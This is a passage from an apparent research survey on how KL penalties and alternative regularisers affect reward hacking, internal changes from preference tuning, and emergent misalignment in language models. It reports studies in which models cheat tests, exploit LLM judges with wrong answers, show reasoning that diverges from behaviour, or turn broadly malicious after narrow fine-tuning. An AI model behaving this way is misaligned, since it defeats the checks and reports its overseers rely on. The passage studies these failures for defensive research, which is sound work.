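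Unlike a KL penalty, the gradient regularisation that Ackermann and colleagues propose does not compare the model with a reference model. Let $J$ be the average proxy reward and $\nabla J$ its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Training maximises

$$J - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2,$$

where γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The model can move as far as it likes, provided that it settles where small changes to its parameters would barely alter the reward. In practice, the code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two indicates which way the slope gets gentler. This adds little time, since generating the answers takes far longer than updating the model.

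The argument that flatness keeps the reward accurate has three steps. Penalising the gradient leads training to flat maxima. At a flat maximum, under certain conditions, similar answers rarely receive very different proxy rewards. And if true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, a proxy that jumps sharply between them must be wrong about at least one. Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting error. Let $P$ be the probability that two of the model's answers lie within a distance δ of each other while their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which true quality can change. The proxy's loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

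$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

provided that $K$ is greater than $L\delta$. With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and 30% of pairs affected, the excess is at least 0.04. A flatter maximum makes $P$ smaller and so removes this source of error.

The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, like the movements of a robot arm, and that the model's choices follow a bell curve. Text has no obvious measure of distance, and in mathematics one changed digit can make a correct answer wrong. A mistaken reward can also stay the same when the text changes. For example, a cheat may pass the tests however the rest of the program is worded, so the proof gives no reason to expect training to avoid it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also distinguishes how sensitive a reward is from whether it is correct.

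### Results against KL penalties and resets

On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes, and it also beat periodic resets of the reference model. Resets won 17.4% of comparisons at 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% at 1.5 billion and 49.2% at 3 billion. These win rates were within about half a percentage point of the KL penalty's at the two smaller sizes and 3.6 points below it at the largest. Resets therefore had no consistent advantage over an ordinary penalty here, although they produced large gains on Reddit summaries.

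Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters with two more starting models and reward models. Gradient regularisation clearly did best where the reward model was weaker. With the most accurate reward model, resets did best, at 42.4%, compared with 40.2% for gradient regularisation and 38.5% for the KL penalty. This fits the claim that flatness helps because it keeps the model away from errors in the reward, since an accurate reward has fewer errors to avoid.

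They then trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. In one version, a fixed rule checked the final answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters read the answer, the reasoning and the correct solution, and gave the reward score. Both versions added smaller rewards for correct formatting. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

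| | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger model trained with the judge learned to earn high scores for wrong answers and lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. With the KL penalty, it solved 55.5% of them, well above where it started. With the same judge, the penalty improved the smaller model's solve rate by only 3.5 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Under the fixed rule, which left much less to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's solve rate by about eight points and barely affected the larger model's.

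These figures may understate what a KL penalty can do. The researchers did not tune the penalty's strength for the mathematics tasks and used β = 0.05, a conservative value from their earlier experiments. They did not tune γ either, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and found the higher one better. The results for the larger model come from single runs.

The results probably differ from those of the AISI experiments because the exploits were different. The judge gave high scores to strange text that the starting model would rarely write, and even a moderate penalty discourages such text. The AISI cheats were short, ordinary code that the prompt had already described. A KL penalty can protect against the first kind of exploit but offers almost no protection against the second, although the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and penalty strengths.

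A milder failure occurred even with a fixed rule. On GSM8K, the unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter model favoured the easy formatting rewards over correct answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Ackermann and colleagues grouped the questions by how often the starting model solved them. The unregularised model's score on the hardest group fell from 15.2% after 250 training steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while its score on the easiest group kept improving slightly. With gradient regularisation, the score on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The differences are small, and this experiment did not include a KL penalty.

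### Restricting the direction of updates

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a short period of training on clean data, with no loophole to exploit, to try to learn which changes to the model are good. Neither a limit on drift nor a preference for flatness specifies this.

A language model's parameters are arranged in large matrices, and training adds a matrix of changes to each one. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits such a change into separate directions and ranks them by size. Deng and colleagues take the few largest directions from the clean training and call them trusted. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient $G$ with

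$$U\Lambda U^{\top}G,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the trusted directions and Λ gives more weight to the larger ones. The formula keeps the part of the gradient that lies along the trusted directions and discards the rest.

The idea came from comparing an honest training run with one that ended in cheating. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed much the same in the honest run, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the cheating run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

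The test used a Qwen model with three billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems containing a loophole, and measured its accuracy without the loophole. Every run included a KL penalty with β = 0.001. The table also includes sharpness-aware minimisation, an older method that favours flat solutions.

| | Highest true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
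| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The KL penalty did not prevent a complete collapse, but it was so weak that a reward advantage of one standard deviation would offset 1,000 nats of drift. The experiment is therefore little evidence about stronger penalties. It is stronger evidence against gradient regularisation, which delayed the cheating but did not stop it. A loophole that works reliably on many problems may be the kind of flat but mistaken reward that the theory does not rule out.

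Restricting the direction preserved the model's abilities but did not raise its peak accuracy much. The models with five and ten trusted directions did not start cheating until about step 200. Based on the reported batch sizes, two passes through the data probably took about 190 steps, so the last column may stop just before these models' accuracy began to fall. With one trusted direction, the model did not reach the same level of cheating within 400 steps.

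Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. It covers one model and one kind of loophole, and it does not compare the method with training more slowly, which could also delay cheating. The method needs some data known to be free of loopholes, which a developer could also use in other ways, such as checking for cheating during training.

### Who still uses a KL penalty

How far these findings apply to the models people use depends partly on whether developers still train with a KL penalty, and published recipes differ. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on one of DeepSeek's open models, keeps the penalty and corrects the usual $k_3$ estimate so that its gradient is right on average. The developers found that the best strength depended on the subject, and that mathematics often benefited from a weak penalty or none. The reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without the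 penalty, as does DAPO. GLM-5 also leaves it out, to speed up learning.

Sources disagree about whether Moonshot AI's Kimi models were trained with a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say Kimi K2 kept the penalty for stability, and the AISI team lists Kimi among the open models trained with a KL-style penalty. But Lambert says the recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because the AISI team counts any per-token term with essentially the same effect as a KL penalty, while Lambert describes Kimi as limiting a different kind of drift.

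That other drift is between the model being trained and the slightly different version that generated its training answers. Lambert writes that it has become the main source of instability for agents that use tools over many turns. The two versions often run on different software, and a long task may begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one. Recent recipes ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions. This keeps each update reliable but does not hold the model near its starting point, so it does not protect against an exploit that the model learns gradually. Lambert considers the KL penalty less necessary with automatic tests because they are much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models, but the AISI runs show that this depends on the tests being sound.

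Developers of closed models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have not said whether their current training uses a KL penalty, so the AISI team could not estimate how likely the mismatch between reasoning and behaviour is in those models. The mismatch could still arise without the penalty, because other common methods can also put pressure on the reasoning. One is on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match another model's probabilities for each token. The team recommends that any company claiming not to train on its models' chain of thought also disclose such indirect pressures.

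## What preference tuning changes inside the model

The UK AISI experiments showed that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it has learned to do. Statistics about its answers can also be a poor guide. Suppose two fine-tuned models write answers of the same length and accuracy. One has learned to include relevant facts, which makes its answers longer, while the other has learned to write long answers, which it usually fills with relevant facts. They behave alike until a prompt calls for a short answer. To tell them apart sooner, researchers have to examine the network itself.

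A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final total. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, which together contribute

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i\cdot x).$$

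Here $x$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are neuron $i$'s learned vectors, and φ is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs. When $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$, the activation $m_i$ is high and the neuron adds a large multiple of $v_i$ to the residual stream.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO stops a model from writing toxic text. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates toxic from harmless online comments. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments in a validation set.

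High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the last layer while GPT-2 completed 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text. The completions became much less toxic. The researchers also found that many neurons whose $v_i$ points in the probe's direction promote swear words and insults.

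The DPO training set contained 24,576 pairs of generated continuations to Wikipedia sentences, with one harmless and one toxic continuation in each pair. Training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. The table gives the toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.245 |
| One toxic neuron's vector subtracted | 0.305 |
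| After DPO | 0.208 |
| After DPO, with seven toxic neurons made easier to trigger | 0.458 |

DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. But the toxic neurons fired less because training had shifted the residual stream away from the directions that trigger them. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons have activations slightly below zero on any given prompt, so each one adds very little, but their combined effect is enough to produce the shift.

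The last row of the table shows that this change was easy to undo. When the researchers multiplied the $k_i$ vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, the model became as toxic as before. The model had kept its ability to write toxic text. This fits the formula for the optimum, which gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference model could give.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL term spread the change thinly over all the layers by discouraging any weight from moving far. They contrast this with work by Samyak Jain and colleagues, in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, without a KL term, concentrated the changes in late layers. But the two projects also used different tasks, and Lee and colleagues did not train a version without the reference model. A KL penalty also applies to output probabilities, not weights, so a large weight change adds nothing to the divergence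 if the outputs stay the same, and a small one can add a lot. Short training with small updates would also leave every weight close to its original value.

The training data may also have shaped the result. The researchers generated the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they later used to find toxic neurons. In pairs written by people, the two continuations might differ in other ways, and training on them might lead to other internal changes.

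### How much the toxic neurons explain

Making toxic neurons easier to trigger can restore toxicity even if DPO did not work mainly by quietening them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the quietening explanation directly with activation patching, which involves copying internal activations from one model or run into another and measuring how the behaviour changes. They ran the original model but set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO works by quietening the toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity.

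They repeated the test on four models. The table gives each result as a share of the drop that DPO produced in the same model.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 closest to the probe's direction | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| All active neurons that promote toxicity and did so less after DPO | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| All neurons that moved the model away from toxicity | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

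The toxic neurons account for about a quarter of the effect in the model that Lee and colleagues studied and much less in the larger models. A narrower set included only neurons that promote at least one word GPT-4o judged toxic. This set contained between 3 and 59 neurons per model and accounted for 20% of the effect in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other models.

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to four groups of neurons, sorted by whether a neuron's vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. After training, neurons pointing toward toxicity became less active and those pointing away became more active. Together, the four groups contain 52% to 58% of each model's neurons.

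But the four groups together include every neuron whose measured contribution to toxicity fell. Patching them leaves out all the neurons that DPO pushed the other way, so it is unsurprising that the effect sometimes exceeds 100%. The result is good evidence that the change is spread across many neurons, but weaker evidence for four distinct mechanisms, because any neuron that helped reduce toxicity would fall into one of the groups by definition.

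Another experiment supports the claim that many small shifts are enough. Without using the DPO model, the researchers adjusted the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models. The edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals slightly less well, a small side effect that DPO mostly avoided.

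Yang and colleagues also think that KL regularisation probably kept the weight changes small but, like Lee and colleagues, they did not vary the penalty. Their results from four models show that DPO can reduce toxicity through small, distributed changes, but not whether a weaker penalty would change how it does so.

### Opposing effects that survive tuning

DPO also leaves some parts of the network working against the behaviour it trains. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, using questions where a supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in pretraining and the preferred answer follows the passage. They switched off the attention layers, which carry information between token positions, one at a time. If switching off a layer weakens the model's preference for that answer, the layer normally supports it.

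Before DPO, at least one layer of Llama-3-8B substantially supported the preferred answer and at least one substantially opposed it on 283 of 300 questions. DPO changed the layers' effects considerably, reversing the average effect in 8 of the 32 layers, but 11 layers still opposed the preferred answer on average. Such conflicts between layers appeared in 289 of 300 cases for Reddit summaries but only 28 of 300 for film reviews, although the scales and thresholds differed between tasks.

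Zhang and colleagues then used these measurements to choose where to intervene. They froze the model and trained small add-ons, with between 256 and 16,384 parameters, that adjust the residual stream at a few points. On Reddit summaries, GPT-J with an add-on beat human-written references 61.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a DPO-trained version and 44.4% for the starting model. On the conflicting questions, an add-on that acted on every token raised the share of Llama's answers containing the right information from 59% to 82%, but none gave only the right answer. With an add-on that acted only on the prompt, 83% of answers contained the right information and 65% gave only the right answer. DPO scored higher on the first measure, at 89%, but lower on the second, at 44%.

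A small intervention can therefore produce much of DPO's effect, but this does not show that DPO works the same way. Steering experiments show only that a direction or component can control a behaviour, and a different change during training might control it just as well.

### Is the change concentrated in a few layers?

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) seems to conflict with the toxicity studies. The paper compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of answers from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of the model's 16 layers, Chaudhury copied the tuned model's internal state into the base model and measured how much more the base model then favoured the preferred answer. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, around layer 8. At layer 9, copying only the four largest directions of variation worked as well as copying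 the whole state.

A second analysis used the distance between the two models' states at each layer to predict the size of the effect. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative, so a larger distance there went with a smaller effect. This makes it harder to interpret layer 8 as the place where the model stores its preferences.

The experiment also doesn't isolate preference tuning. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so the difference between the versions includes everything that taught the model to follow instructions. A layer's internal state also contains what all earlier layers have added, so although copying the state at layer 8 has a strong effect, the weights that produced that state could be anywhere before it.

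The conflict with Yang and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. They found that the push away from toxicity grew toward the later layers, but they note that this trend may be partly due to measuring it with a probe from the last layer. Also, changes spread over many layers can still combine into a simple shift that is easiest to copy at one point in the model.

### Style features and honesty features

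Toxicity studies start with a concept that the researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder can suggest which concepts to look at. It is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector $x$ as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to $x$ while penalising the total activation in $f$, which keeps most features at zero. Researchers then label each feature, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate it. The features can be easier to interpret than single neurons, and changing them can steer the model. But an autoencoder may miss features that matter, split one concept among several features or combine unrelated concepts in one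 feature, and the labels can be wrong.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) used this method to see what preference tuning rewards. The researchers froze two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained an adapter that could raise or lower autoencoder features at one layer. A language model then used the features' descriptions to identify "style" features, which concern punctuation, lists and other formatting, and "alignment" features, which concern ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty.

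With the adapter on, style-related features rose from 19% to about 50% of active features in the smaller model and from 12% to 42% in the larger one. The share of alignment-related features roughly halved in both. To find out which changes helped, the researchers switched off the adapter's control over each category and measured the training loss, where lower is better.

| | 2 billion | 9 billion |
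|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Style features mattered far more than alignment features in the smaller model and clearly more in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking". But in the larger model, more than half of the improvement remained when both categories were switched off, so most of it must have come from features with neither label. These could include signs of a relevant or well-explained answer. A feature labelled "honesty" may also respond to text about honesty without making the model honest, so the style and alignment labels don't separate superficial features from genuine ones.

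The researchers also trained new adapters that could not use style features. The larger model's loss was 2.62, nearly as low as with style, so style was a convenient but unnecessary way to fit the preference data. Scores on a truthfulness test rose from 56.1% to 60.1% for the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% for the larger one.

These adapters don't represent normal fine-tuned models well. With the full adapter, the larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and it solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, down from 76%. Removing style features raised the win rate only to 5.6%. Ferrao and colleagues trained with SimPO, which has no reference model, and suggest that without a KL penalty the adapter pushed style features to extremes, but they did not train an adapter with a penalty for comparison. The missing penalty can't be the whole cause, because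 the larger model solved 78% of the mathematics problems after others fully fine-tuned it with SimPO. Forcing all the learning through features at a single layer probably contributed.

### Six algorithms, with and without a reference model

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of the reference model's effect. The researchers tuned three small chat models with six algorithms, using versions of the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback. PPO had a KL penalty with β = 0.05, while DPO and KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad, include a reference model in their losses. GRPO ran with β = 0, which removes its KL penalty. SimPO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, need no reference model.

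The researchers trained linear probes on the models' internal vectors to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer.

| | Reference model or KL penalty | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| KTO | yes | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| GRPO | no | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| PPO | yes | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
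| SimPO | no | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | yes | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | no | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Whether an algorithm had a reference model or penalty did not predict its effect. KTO and GRPO made preferred answers easier to distinguish, PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing, and DPO and ORPO made preferred answers harder to distinguish in two of the three models. Each pair includes one algorithm with a reference model or penalty and one without.

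This is evidence against a large, uniform effect of the reference model, but a smaller one remains possible. The algorithms differ in many other ways, including their learning rates, which varied by a factor of ten. PPO and SimPO may have left the internal vectors unchanged only because they hardly changed the models. Sinha and colleagues did not match the models by KL distance. They also took the probe's examples from each algorithm's own version of the dataset, so some of the differences may come from the examples.

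A model may write better answers without representing the difference between good and bad ones more clearly, so probe accuracy is not a measure of answer quality either. After DPO, Llama scored 6.45 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, slightly above the starting model's 6.33, even though the probe had become less accurate.

The researchers used crosscoders to see how the features themselves had changed. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both models with one list of features but gives each feature a separate vector in each model. If the two vectors are similar, the models share the feature. If one is much longer, tuning has strengthened or weakened the feature. If they point in different directions, tuning has rotated it. A feature whose vector has almost no length in one model seems to belong only to the other, although the method can produce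 such features by mistake.

All six algorithms kept most of the starting model's features. Sinha and colleagues report that DPO rotated many of the shared features and ORPO weakened many, which could explain why preferences became harder to read. KTO added some features that helped to separate good answers from bad. These results don't identify what the features represent, so they can't show whether tuning favoured accuracy or formatting.

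The crosscoders also had technical problems. About 95% of their features never became active. In four of the six Llama comparisons, they failed to meet the researchers' own standard for a valid crosscoder, which was to explain 75% of the variation in both models. The paper's separate analysis with sparse autoencoders refers to feature 15,132, although it gives the total as 4,096. The probe results are more reliable than these feature counts.

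### Energy loss as a sign of reward hacking

Researchers can also monitor training without identifying any features. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define the energy of an internal vector as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A layer's energy loss is

$$\Delta E = \|h_{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h_{\text{out}}\|_1,$$

averaged over the tokens of an answer. If a layer receives (3, −1, 2) and returns (2, −1, 1), the energy falls from 6 to 4 and the loss is 2.

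Energy loss in the last layer rose steadily during PPO in four models with seven or eight billion parameters, trained on conversations and summaries. Answers that GPT-4 identified as showing signs of reward hacking, such as heavy repetition or excessive caution, typically had much higher energy loss than normal ones. Other layers sometimes showed a similar pattern, but less consistently.

Miao and colleagues argue that high energy loss goes with answers that depend less on the prompt. They prove that the mutual information between prompt and answer, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is at most

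$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2},$$

where σ is a positive constant and α is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. But by this definition α is just the average energy loss with its sign reversed, so the expectation is the variance of the energy loss across prompts. If training raises energy loss by the same amount on every prompt, the limit does not move. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a general rise should be harmful. The paper has a second theorem, based on the energy leaving the last layer, that fits better, because most of the rise came from a fall in that energy. Even so, lowering an upper limit does not force the quantity below it to fall. The measurements are better evidence, since answers with very high energy loss did depend less on their prompts.

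The researchers turned the signal into a regulariser called EPPO, which subtracts from the reward

$$\eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{SFT}} - \Delta E_{\text{RL}}\big|.$$

Here η sets the strength, and the two terms are the last layer's energy loss in the supervised model and in the model being trained. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose EPPO's answers over those of PPO with a KL penalty, then how often it chose PPO's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

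| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59%, 11% | 46%, 21% | 51%, 20% | 57%, 18% |
| Llama2-7B | 49%, 22% | 56%, 21% | 41%, 26% | 55%, 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 38%, 26% | 36%, 34% | 41%, 21% | 49%, 21% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59%, 12% | 46%, 23% | 47%, 17% | 51%, 15% |

EPPO won more often than it lost in every case, though barely for Mistral on harmlessness. In these experiments, the KL penalty kept PPO from reward hacking but also limited how much the model improved. Without the penalty, PPO's win rate fell sharply late in training.

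EPPO still compares the model with a fixed reference, but it restrains only the energy loss in one layer. A KL penalty restrains every output probability, so EPPO leaves the model more freedom to change its answers. EPPO's success suggests that a KL penalty blocks some useful changes along with harmful ones. However, energy loss does not indicate which feature a model is exploiting. A model could also learn to exploit the reward while keeping its energy loss normal, especially once training penalises that signal.

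### Shallow changes and superficial features

Researchers often call the effects of preference tuning "shallow". This can mean that the weights hardly moved, that the change is easy to undo or, in work on refusals, that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. None of these meanings describes what the model learned to prefer. Whether a feature is superficial depends on its effect on the answer, not on where in the network the model computes it.

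DPO training made GPT-2's text less toxic, which was the goal itself rather than a proxy for it. But the change was shallow, since the model's weights hardly changed and boosting seven neurons undid the training. Yang and colleagues are right to call such safety fragile, because a user or a later stage of training might undo it.

Large changes inside a model don't show that it has learned a genuine feature. ORPO changed Llama's internal features more than most of the algorithms that Sinha and colleagues tried, and the model's score on a conversation benchmark dropped from 6.33 to 2.12. A preference for long answers could also involve every layer, since the model has to plan more points and keep the text going.

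A KL penalty depends only on output probabilities, so it doesn't directly affect how deep the changes inside the model go. If it does make them shallower, it must do so by altering the path that training takes. Shallower changes still wouldn't show whether the model had learned to be accurate or just to look accurate.

### The missing experiment

In a direct test, researchers would train copies of one model on the same data with the same reward, changing only the penalty strength β, with several random seeds at each setting, including β = 0. They would save many checkpoints from each run and measure each checkpoint's KL distance on the same prompts. They could then compare models at the same distance, such as a strongly penalised model that has settled at 5 nats and an unpenalised one that has reached 5 nats but whose distance is still increasing. Without this matching, a difference between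 the models might only mean that one had moved further from the starting model.

The reward should contain a known flaw. It could give one point for a correct answer and half a point for a numbered list, on questions where a list doesn't help the reader. Researchers would then know that correctness is the genuine feature and the list a superficial one, without having to guess from an automatic label.

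The researchers would look inside the models for the features behind each behaviour. Training one crosscoder on all the checkpoints together would let them describe every model with the same set of features, including any that appeared only during tuning. A model might have a feature for writing lists without using it to earn reward, so the researchers would have to switch that feature off, measure how much of the reward gain disappeared, and compare that with the effect of switching off random features of similar size. They would check the internal results against new prompts on which a list makes the answer worse.

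The three views predict different outcomes:

- **The penalty steers toward genuine quality.** At the same KL distance, switching off the list feature removes less of the gain in models trained with a stronger penalty.
- **The penalty only sets the distance.** Switching it off removes about the same share at every penalty strength, as long as the distances match.
- **The penalty protects wording and favours simple features.** The list feature accounts for more of the gain at 1 nat than at 10. To show that the limit on distance is the cause, and not just the order in which models learn, a model held at 1 nat would have to keep relying on lists however long it trained.

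Sinha and colleagues come closest to this design, but they compared different algorithms without varying the penalty within any one of them or matching KL distances. Miao and colleagues did train PPO with several KL penalties, to make its comparison with EPPO fair. The studies by Lee, Yang, Ferrao, Zhang and Chaudhury do not report varying the penalty, so their claims about its internal effects remain hypotheses.

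## Does a penalty decide whether a lesson is learned narrowly or broadly?

Training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. A KL penalty can keep the bad behaviour from spreading, and this is the clearest case of a penalty changing what a model learns. The result depends on which prompts researchers use to compute the penalty.

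### Emergent misalignment

Flawed training answers are not enough to cause the wider misbehaviour. *TAME* (2026), a study of which training tokens matter, notes that presenting the same insecure code in a harmless educational context largely prevented it. The model therefore seems to learn something about the intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

Later experiments produced emergent misalignment with bad medical, legal and financial advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found it after reinforcement learning on reasoning models. The UK AISI team saw some misbehaviour outside coding in models that had learned to cheat on tests.

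A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn at least two lessons. The narrow one is to give bad advice about medicine, and the general one is to be harmful whatever the subject. Either lesson would produce the training answers, but ordinary fine-tuning tends to teach the general one. The two may be ends of a scale. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that distance from the training data, measured in the model's internal activations, strongly predicts the model's misalignment.

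### A penalty on prompts from other domains

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, tested whether a model could learn the narrow lesson alone. They added a KL penalty computed on prompts from outside medicine. A loss of this kind has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{other}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

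where the first term fits the bad medical advice and the second compares the two models on the other prompts. The resulting model gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally.

The narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Soligo and colleagues' explanation that the general solution is more stable and requires a smaller change to the parameters, measured by its norm. The narrow solution is fragile, and after a little more training without the penalty, the misalignment spreads to other subjects again.

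Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule instead. They found no strong run with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, although a search over schedules can't rule out others.

One plausible reason is that a pretrained model already has internal features for malicious characters. Strengthening them directly makes bad medical advice more likely, whereas to learn the narrow lesson, the model must also distinguish medical questions from others. If so, making the domain more obvious should make the narrow lesson easier to learn. The LessWrong post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that clearer hints of a narrow domain reduced general misalignment, though the models still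 misbehaved within the domain.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

The usual KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the original on the training prompts. If a narrowly misaligned model and a generally misaligned one give the same answers to medical questions, they have the same KL divergence from the original on those questions, so a penalty computed there can't directly favour either.

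The two models differ on other prompts. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of non-medical questions and the generally misaligned model gives them to 20%. The misaligned model's divergence from the reference on those questions is then at least 0.2·ln(0.2/0.001) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.999) = 0.88 nats, while a perfectly narrow model has none. If both fit the medical data equally well, any positive β favours the narrow model.

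This gives only limited support to the view that the penalty steers models toward genuine quality. A KL penalty can select between two solutions that explain the training data equally well, as Hubinger and colleagues hoped. But the researchers supplied the missing information themselves, because by choosing the prompts they in effect specified where the model should not change.

The penalty also didn't improve the lesson. The narrow model still gives harmful medical advice, because nothing in the loss discourages it. The same penalty would keep a good lesson narrow too. If a developer trained a model to admit uncertainty about medicine and penalised changes to its answers on every other subject, the penalty would push the model to stay overconfident about law.

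### The usual kind of penalty as a defence

Kaczér and colleagues tested the more common design, which computes the KL divergence on the training data itself. They were thinking of companies that let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. A customer's data might accidentally cause emergent misalignment, so the company needs a defence that works during training and still lets the model learn the customer's task.

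They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, each with 5,400 training examples. GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. Here β sets the penalty's weight relative to the supervised loss, so its values aren't comparable with those used in reinforcement learning.

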